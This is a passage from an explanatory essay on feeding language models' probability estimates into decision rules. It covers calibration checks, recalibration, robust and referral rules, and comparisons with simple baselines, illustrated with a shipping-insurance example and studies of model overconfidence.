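After training on probabilities, the model made little use of its better estimates when it made decisions separately, so a wrapper would have gained five times as much as the model did. After training on decisions, the model chose far better, but its reported probabilities barely improved, so a wrapper would have missed nearly all of the benefit. A task based on clinical notes produced the same pattern. A model trained mainly on the results of its actions may therefore be a poor source of probabilities for a wrapper.

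### Models' estimates of their own success

Sun and colleagues' tasks contain all the data needed to calculate the probability. In practice, a model often has to judge something less certain, such as whether it will succeed at a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by offering models paid work.

Each model was offered 512 sequences of nine contracts. Each contract asked for a short Python program, and the model earned $1 if the program worked and lost $1 if it failed. For every contract, the model gave its probability of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model would therefore earn nothing on average by accepting every contract, and nothing by declining them all. If it knew in advance which programs would work and accepted only those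 contracts, it would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

Barkan and colleagues looked for the stated probability above which each model accepted contracts, and they let this cutoff vary with the profit so far. The cutoffs correctly predicted almost all the decisions, so the models chose roughly as expected-utility maximization implies, given their own estimates.

The estimates were too high. Every model's average stated probability of success stayed above 0.5, even after the model had failed half of its earlier tasks. GPT-4.1 accepted about as many contracts at the end of a sequence as at the start, and its profit stayed near zero.

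Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline more offers. By the fifth contract it accepted about half, the ideal rate, and its profits rose. Most of the improvement came from requiring a higher probability of success before accepting. Its stated probabilities fell only slightly, and it got no better at telling tasks it could solve from those it couldn't.

Barkan and colleagues interpret the high cutoffs as risk aversion, which they found in every model. But the prompt included instructions to maximize profit, decline any contract the model wasn't confident about and learn from past failures, which may have led models to discount their own estimates because they had been too high. A model that does this will also require a higher stated probability, and the fitted utility function can't be used to tell this discounting from a dislike of risk.

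A hand-coded wrapper would probably have earned less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on its own, because Sonnet's caution partly made up for its overconfidence. Each contract would gain or lose $1, so a wrapper that maximized expected profit would have accepted every contract with a stated probability above 0.5. These would have included all the contracts Sonnet accepted above its stricter cutoff, plus others it had learned to decline.

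The same study found overconfidence in two other experiments. All the models overestimated how many of 1,140 coding tasks they could solve, although newer Claude models overestimated by less. On about 500 longer programming tasks, the researchers asked for a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models that reasoned did no better than those that didn't. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may be less overconfident.

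*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models chose much less rationally. They earned less, often much less, than if they had followed their own stated confidence, and their regret grew as the penalty for errors rose. The stakes may explain the difference. Barkan and colleagues' contracts always paid and cost $1, so the models never had to adjust their cutoff to a new penalty. The penalties changed in the refusal tests described earlier, and some models took poor account of them.

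### How far the rule limits the choice

A wrapper that applies the rule perfectly can still choose almost any action, depending on the numbers it receives. If the utilities are fixed and the model supplies only the probabilities, any action that is best in some state becomes the computed choice when the model gives that state a probability close enough to 1. The wrapper can sometimes choose an action that isn't best in any state, too. At Mozilla, for example, asking a person is never the best option once the cause of a failure is known, but it is the computed choice for every probability between 0.125 and 0.75.

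If the utilities are fixed, the rule excludes only actions that are worse in every state than some other action or a random mix of other actions, whatever probabilities the model gives. For example, the code will never choose an insurance policy that costs 700 when another company sells the same policy for 600. If the model also supplies the utilities, the rule excludes no actions, because the model can give the more expensive policy a higher utility, perhaps for better service, and the code will then choose it.

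Maximizing expected utility is therefore no evidence that a decision is good. Even a correct rule limits the choice only as far as something limits the probabilities and utilities it uses. For a shipment, probabilities of 0.05 and 0.07 look equally reasonable but lead to opposite choices, so a slight bias in a model's estimates can be enough to select the option it tends to favour.

The best reply is that people can check the inputs one by one, which they can't do when the model gives only a choice. The firm can check the 600 against the insurer's quote, the 10,000 against the invoice, and the 0.04 against its records of similar shipments. For the probability, it only needs to know whether the true value is above 0.06.

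Using the same estimate for several decisions makes a bias easier to notice. If the firm also uses the 0.04 to price a delivery guarantee and the figure is too low, it will charge too little, and claims will soon exceed the income from the guarantee.

These checks require evidence to compare the probabilities and utilities with. A firm that has shipped goods on the same route for years has plenty of evidence about the probability of a loss. It has far less for a new route or a disaster that has never happened. Its invoices also can't confirm a utility that the code has fitted to a model's rankings.

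## Correcting the inputs, changing the rule and testing the result

Suppose the firm does have years of records and finds from them that the model's forecasts are *fully calibrated*, meaning that shipments given the same loss probability are lost at that rate. The expected utilities in the code are then the true averages for each group of shipments that share a forecast, so the action with the highest computed value is the best one for that group. The *plug-in rule*, which picks the best action as if the reported probabilities were true, is therefore the best rule that uses only the forecast.

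This holds whatever the utilities are, so a trader with a threshold of 0.02 and a firm with a threshold of 0.06 can both rely on the same forecasts. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a person who should take an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 0.25. If the forecasts are calibrated, the person's total utility over many days matches what they expected from the forecasts, and no other threshold would have given a higher total.

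But calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative, like those of a model that reports the overall loss rate every time. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, note that acting on calibrated forecasts is never worse than acting on the overall rate. It may be no better, though, and the guarantee covers only rules that use nothing but the forecast. A manager who also looks at the route might therefore make better decisions than the code.

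A firm with enough records can check full calibration for a single yes-or-no event. If the model rounds to the nearest tenth, it has only 11 possible forecasts for two outcomes, but 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. Each forecast needs its own group of past cases. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Nobody could collect enough for the choice between apples and avocados, which has 729 states.

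### Calibration for one decision

Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker condition, *decision calibration*. Differences between forecasts matter only if they lead to different actions, so this condition groups cases by action instead of by forecast and requires the average forecast in each group to match how often the event happened. The full definition requires this for every possible utility table with a given number of actions. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that this is computationally hard to achieve in general, but a wrapper with a known table needs only one comparison per action.

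Here is the check for 1,000 of the firm's past shipments:

| Forecast | Shipments | Code's choice | Predicted losses | Actual losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 400 | Go uninsured | 8 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 300 | Go uninsured | 12 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 200 | Insure | 20 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 100 | Insure | 20 | 15 |

The four forecasts are decision-calibrated for this choice, even though none is right on its own, because predicted losses equal actual losses in both groups, with 20 among the 700 uninsured shipments and 40 among the 300 insured ones.

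Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that decision calibration is enough to make the plug-in rule optimal in the worst case. If the firm knows only that its forecasts are decision-calibrated, many patterns of true loss rates are possible. No other rule based on the forecasts has a better result under its least favourable pattern than the plug-in rule has under its own.

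The proof relies on the fact that the plug-in rule's cost depends only on the number of losses in each group, which decision calibration fixes. In the example, the cost is 20 × 10,000 + 300 × 600 = 380,000, whichever of the uninsured shipments go missing. In one possible pattern, every forecast is exactly right, and no rule can cost less than the plug-in rule. Every other rule therefore costs at least 380,000 in at least one possible pattern.

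A firm with decision-calibrated forecasts also knows its average costs in advance. Zhao and colleagues consider this important because many outcomes become known late or never. Checking for decision calibration also reveals the optimizer's curse, because it compares estimates with results only for the actions the code picked.

A rule with a worst-case guarantee may not be the best rule for the true pattern. In the table, 6.7% of the shipments with a forecast of 0.04 went missing, which is above the threshold of 0.06. Insuring them would have saved the firm an average of 67 per shipment. The guarantee also doesn't apply to individual shipments. A model that always reports the overall loss rate passes this check too.

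The result also applies only to one threshold. If the price of insurance fell to 300, the threshold would be 0.03, and the code would insure the shipments with a forecast of 0.04. The uninsured group would then have 8 predicted losses and no actual ones, so the same forecasts would fail the check. Kiyani and colleagues show that one set of forecasts can be decision-calibrated for several decisions at once, but each decision needs its own check.

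A firm whose shipments differ in value has many thresholds. For this case, Qiao and Zhao offer a measure called *step calibration error*. For every cutoff, the code adds up the predicted losses and the actual losses among shipments with forecasts up to that cutoff. The error is the largest gap between the two totals. In the table, the gaps are 8, 0, 5 and 0, so the error is 8. A small error limits how much anyone who acts on the forecasts can lose compared with always taking the same action, whatever their threshold. Most other measures of calibration error don't guarantee this.

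### Recalibrating on past outcomes

If the forecasts fail the check, the most direct fix is to correct them. When shipments with a forecast loss probability of about 0.04 are lost 10% of the time, the code should use 0.10 and buy the insurance.

The firm needs enough cases to be sure that the gap between the forecast and the loss rate isn't due to chance. With 100 shipments and a loss rate of 0.10, the standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.03, so the gap of 0.06 is two standard errors. That is fairly good evidence that the forecast is wrong, but weaker evidence that the decision is wrong, because the loss rate is only 0.04 above the threshold. The firm would need 225 shipments for that smaller gap to equal two standard errors.

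Few firms have that many cases for every forecast. A common solution is *Platt scaling*, which fits one curve to all of them:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

Here p is the reported probability, p′ is the corrected one, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit past outcomes. If a is 1, the correction multiplies the odds by a constant. Raising 0.04 to 0.10 multiplies the odds by 2.67, and the same factor raises 0.02 to 0.05. The corrected probability is above 0.06 whenever the reported one is above 0.023, so for a choice between two actions, recalibration has the same effect as moving the threshold.

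So the curve only has to be right near the threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves a version of this for medical risk scores. A recalibrated score leads to the best decisions that any recalibration of it can achieve if and only if it is calibrated at the decision threshold. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that acting on suitably recalibrated forecasts cannot lower average utility, whatever the utility function.

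In *Beyond Ranking*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested Platt scaling on Jev, a commercial *decision model*. Decision models return a probability for each option they are given instead of writing text, which makes them an obvious component for a wrapper. Jev's vendor promises calibrated probabilities, but when Jev judged whether text passages were relevant to a search query, human assessors considered only 66% of the passages it gave a probability above 0.9 to be relevant.

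The researchers fitted the two numbers to 2,257 judgements from 2019 and applied them to judgements from 2021 on a new collection of texts. Jev's Brier score improved from 0.213 to 0.147, and its expected calibration error fell from 0.211 to 0.100 (lower is better for both). Decisions based on the probabilities improved less. When code used them to choose how many passages to return for each query, its score rose from 0.618 to 0.638 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.506 for always returning ten passages.

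The correction did not carry over reliably to other subjects. On four collections that included news and questions about Covid, the same two numbers worsened Jev's average Brier score from 0.197 to 0.214. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports a similar problem with conventional text classifiers. A correction fitted to texts from the new domain reduced their calibration error there to 0.059, but one fitted to the original domain reduced it only to 0.10–0.12. A firm that ships both chemicals and furniture should therefore check whether one correction works for both.

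Recalibration also can't separate cases that received the same number. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found that Jev, which rounds to two decimals, gave one option a probability of exactly 1.00 in about three quarters of its answers. Risks of 0.001 and 0.004 would both appear as 0.00, so any recalibration curve would give them the same value, even if the decision threshold were 0.002.

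With more than two outcomes, the code can correct the forecasts group by group. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm looks for the division of cases among actions that produces the largest gaps between forecasts and outcomes, then shifts the forecasts in each group by that group's average error. These shifts move some cases across a threshold, so the algorithm repeats the search until the gaps are small.

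They tried the method on a model that classifies images of skin lesions into seven conditions. In one example, a hospital used the model's probabilities to decide whether to treat a patient, and its actual losses were generally much greater than the predicted ones. After recalibration, the two almost matched. Across 500 randomly generated loss tables, the decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit on these images was an accurate forecast of the losses.

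### A more cautious rule

When the firm's records are too limited to establish decision calibration, it can change the decision rule instead of the forecasts. Under Kiyani and colleagues' *robust rule*, the firm chooses the policy with the highest worst-case average utility across all patterns of true probabilities compatible with what it knows.

If the firm knows nothing about the quality of the forecasts, the robust rule ignores them and insures every shipment, because the worst outcome is 9,400 with insurance and 0 without it. If the forecasts are decision-calibrated, the robust rule is the same as the plug-in rule. In an intermediate case, the firm knows only that forecasts between 0 and 0.10 are right on average, and that their average is 0.05. The robust rule then treats every forecast in that range as 0.05 and leaves even a shipment with a forecast of 0.09 uninsured. A builder who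 recalibrates forecasts in ranges should therefore start a new range at the decision threshold, which makes the forecasts decision-calibrated and the plug-in rule safe again.

Kiyani and colleagues compared the two rules on two datasets. In one, a bike-sharing company chooses one of three levels of capacity for each day, and in the other, an investor chooses how much to invest in Californian housing. A small neural network made the forecasts. All that the robust rule could rely on was that the forecast errors were uncorrelated with the forecasts, which follows approximately from the way the network learned. The table shows the average utility:

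| Test data | Bikes, plug-in | Bikes, robust | Housing, plug-in | Housing, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for the plug-in rule | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |
| Worst case for the robust rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |

On unaltered data, the robust rule yielded 2% less utility than the plug-in rule for bikes and 4% less for housing. In the plug-in rule's worst case, it yielded 5% and 7% more. The worst cases are artificial, because the researchers altered the outcomes to do as much harm as the known property of the forecasts allows. If these were the only two possibilities, the robust rule would have the higher expected utility only if the worst case had a probability above 37% for bikes or 45% for housing, and few firms have reason to think it that likely.

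The robust rule also requires records, because a probability that a language model writes in its reply has no guaranteed property like the network's. The builder would have to create such a property, for example by fitting a linear regression of past outcomes on the reported probabilities.

### Handing over the close cases

Another way to be cautious is to refer decisions to a person when the estimate is near a threshold. Suppose a reviewer can find out each shipment's true risk, which is equally likely to be 0.04 above or 0.04 below the model's figure. At a reported risk of 0.06, both actions have an expected cost of 600. With a review, the firm leaves the shipment uninsured if the true risk is 0.02, at an expected cost of 200, and insures it for 600 if the true risk is 0.10. The average is 400, so the review is worth 200. It is worth 100 at a reported risk of 0.04 or 0.08, and nothing at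 0.10 or above.

The size of the model's errors affects the value of a review as much as the distance from the threshold does. If the true risk is only 0.01 above or below the reported risk, a review at the threshold is worth 50, because either choice is nearly as good as the other. The builder can compare these values with the cost of the reviewer's time, or add "ask a person" to the table as another action.

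If no reviewer is available, the code can use a default. Insuring a shipment with a reported risk of 0.05 loses 100 if the report is right and saves 400 if the true risk is 0.10, so insuring by default makes sense only if the firm has some reason to think the model's reports are too low.

Brom and Weigang give the rule for a system that can either act on its most likely answer or ask for a review. If a wrong action costs C_e and a review costs C_r, the system should act alone only when its confidence is above

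1 − C_r / C_e

If a wrong action costs 1,000 and a review costs 50, the threshold is 0.95. The formula assumes that the confidence is calibrated.

Many organisations instead set a target, such as 95% accuracy among the cases the system decides alone, and choose the lowest confidence threshold that reached it on past cases. Brom and Weigang found that thresholds chosen this way missed the target in 147 of 190 evaluations, even though the new cases came from the same population as the past ones. The lowest threshold that reached the target on past cases often did so by chance. A method called Learn then Test accepts a threshold only if there is strong statistical evidence that it meets the target, and its thresholds met the target in all 190 evaluations.

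Such evidence requires checking many decisions. A closely related method needs at least 58 checked decisions for a 95% guarantee, even if none of them is wrong, and 298 for a 99% guarantee.

### Missing and misleading records

These corrections all rely on past outcomes. A new route has none, and a correction from other routes may not fit it. But the firm can insure everything at first while the wrapper records what it would have done. The firm learns whether each shipment arrived, insured or not, so after a few hundred shipments it can check the forecasts without having relied on them.

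A correction can also stop working when the cases change. Brom and Weigang chose a confidence threshold for Jev on English requests, with a target of 95% accuracy, and then used it in 51 other language settings. It met the target in only 8 of them. Ordinary typing errors were also enough to make a threshold chosen on clean text miss its target. In simulations where the cases changed over time and the model became less accurate, rechecking the threshold every period met the target more often than the alternatives did. A firm should also recheck the threshold when the model's developer releases a new version.

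The hardest problem arises when the firm sees only the result of the action it chose. Suppose the model gives 1,000 of a bank's payments a fraud probability of 0.30, the true rate is 0.05, and the code blocks them all. The bank will never discover the mistake, because it learns whether a payment was fraudulent only if it lets the payment through.

One remedy is to let a small random sample through. If the bank releases 50 of these payments, it should expect 15 frauds under the model's estimate, but only 2 or 3 under a true rate of 0.05. Later analyses have to count each released payment 20 times, since it stands for 20 that the code would have blocked. Random exceptions are acceptable for small payments, but hardly for a hospital deciding whom to treat. There, the builder may have to rely on cases from before the wrapper existed or from places that don't use it.

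### Comparing the wrapper with simple policies

Even a wrapper with reasonable forecasts can be worse than no wrapper at all, so a test should begin with simple alternatives. Suppose the firm runs its wrapper on 2,000 past shipments. The code would have insured 400, of which 40 went missing. The table gives the average cost per shipment for two cases, in which either 48 or 112 of the other 1,600 went missing:

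| Policy | 3% of uninsured shipments lost | 7% of uninsured shipments lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | 360 | 680 |
| Never insure | 440 | 760 |
| Always insure | 600 | 600 |
| Overall loss rate for every shipment | 440 | 600 |
| Probability of 0.5 for every shipment | 600 | 600 |

The wrapper is the cheapest policy if 3% of the uninsured shipments went missing, but if 7% did, the firm would save 80 per shipment by ignoring the model and insuring everything.

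Replacing the model's forecasts with the overall loss rate for every shipment tests whether the forecasts add any information. This baseline insures either every shipment or none when all have the same threshold, but it is harder to beat when shipments differ in value and price. Replacing the forecasts with uniform probabilities tests whether they matter to the decision at all, which was doubtful in the crop experiments.

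The most important comparison is with direct prompting of the same model, given the same information and costs, because it shows what the code adds. The two methods differ in cost only on shipments where they choose differently, so the builder should look at those first.

Medical researchers have a standard measure for such comparisons, called *net benefit*:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1 − t)

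Here n is the number of cases, t is the decision threshold, TP is the number of true positives (insured shipments that went missing) and FP is the number of false positives (insured shipments that arrived). For the firm's threshold of 0.06, t/(1 − t) is the ratio of the two error costs, 600 and 9,400, so net benefit is in units of 9,400. In the first case in the table, net benefit is 40/2,000 − 360/2,000 × 0.0638 = 0.0085. Multiplying by 9,400 gives 80, the wrapper's saving per shipment compared with never insuring.

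Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, used net benefit to study what miscalibration does to decisions. They simulated models that differed in how well they separated high risks from low ones, and then distorted the probabilities. Every distortion reduced net benefit, and some made a model worse than treating everyone or treating no one. This could happen in two situations:

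- The model underestimated risks, and the threshold was below the overall frequency of the event. Treating everyone was then sometimes better.
- The model overestimated risks, and the threshold was above the overall frequency. Treating no one was then sometimes better.

Models whose predicted risks were too extreme could fail in both ways, while those whose predicted risks were too close to the overall frequency lost some of their benefit but never did worse than both simple policies. A builder who is unsure about a model's forecasts therefore has a reason to move them towards the overall frequency.

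Van Calster and Vickers also give a real example. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that turn out to contain only benign tissue. The researchers took a model built on 150 patients in Norway to predict who had benign tissue, and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. Only 27% of the Indiana patients had benign tissue, compared with 52% in Norway, and the model's predicted probabilities were too extreme. At thresholds up to 0.15, the model did worse than assuming that every patient had benign tissue, and between 0.65 and 0.90 it did worse than assuming that none did. Recalibration removed both problems, but the researchers fitted the correction to the same 315 patients, so it looks better than it would on new ones.

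Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows exactly when a model beats both treating every case and treating none. For the firm, the wrapper beats never insuring if more than 6% of the insured shipments go missing, and it beats always insuring if less than 6% of the uninsured ones do. These conditions are easier to satisfy than decision calibration because each rate only has to be on the right side of the threshold. In the second case in the table, 7% of the uninsured shipments went missing, so the wrapper did worse than always insuring.

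Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2015), in *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models*, report that calibrated forecasts are enough to avoid doing worse than either policy. Hoessly adds that this holds only on average and only for the cases as a whole. A wrapper can save the firm money overall but, on one dangerous route, still do worse than always insuring, so the firm should run the check separately for each main route.

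### Running the test

The wrapper should be tested on different cases from those used to correct it. *Cite What You Explore* (2026), which uses language models to predict diseases from medical records, fitted the recalibration curve to one group of patients and applied it unchanged to another. The researchers then compared the net benefit of using the predictions with that of reviewing every patient, at thresholds below, near and above the frequency of disease. A firm can similarly fit the correction to older shipments and test it on newer ones.

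The main result should be the average cost or utility of the decisions, because accuracy can be badly misleading. In the first case in the table, the wrapper made the choice that turned out best for 1,592 of 2,000 shipments, or 80%. A policy of never insuring did so for 96%, because most shipments arrive, but it cost the firm more than the wrapper did. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, criticize accuracy for ignoring how the consequences of errors differ.

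Forecast scores are still useful for finding the cause of a bad result. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that Jev usually identified the most likely outcome but overstated its probability. This error wouldn't affect a system that needs only the most likely outcome, but a wrapper uses the probability itself. If a wrapper's decisions are poor and its forecasts are miscalibrated, recalibration is worth trying. If the forecasts are calibrated but hardly vary, the model needs better information.

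The test should also include several wordings of the prompt. Shi and colleagues fixed their alternative descriptions before measuring how much the wording mattered, so nobody could choose the one with the best results afterwards. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiment, Jev's Brier scores ranged from 0.196 to 0.322 across eight wordings of the same question. Recalibrating separately for each wording brought every score to 0.156 or lower. A correction is therefore specific to its prompt, and a builder who edits the prompt has to fit the correction again.

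The list of possible outcomes needs the same treatment. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found that every option added to a question changed the odds Jev gave the right answer against its strongest rival. If adding "several weeks late" to the list changes the odds of a loss against an arrival, the firm should fix the list before recalibrating.

Finally, the builder has to estimate how much of the result could be due to chance. In the first case in the table, the wrapper saved 80 per shipment compared with never insuring. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of losses among the insured shipments, which was 40 and would typically vary by about 6. Each loss changes the saving by 5 per shipment, so the standard error is about 30. The saving is probably real, but it could be much smaller than 80.

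This calculation assumes that shipments get lost independently. If each ship carries 20 shipments and loses them all when it sinks, 2,000 shipments provide only as much evidence as 100 voyages. At a 5% loss rate, the standard error is then 2.2 percentage points instead of 0.5. The firm should count voyages rather than shipments, and a builder testing a wrapper on crops should likewise count seasons.
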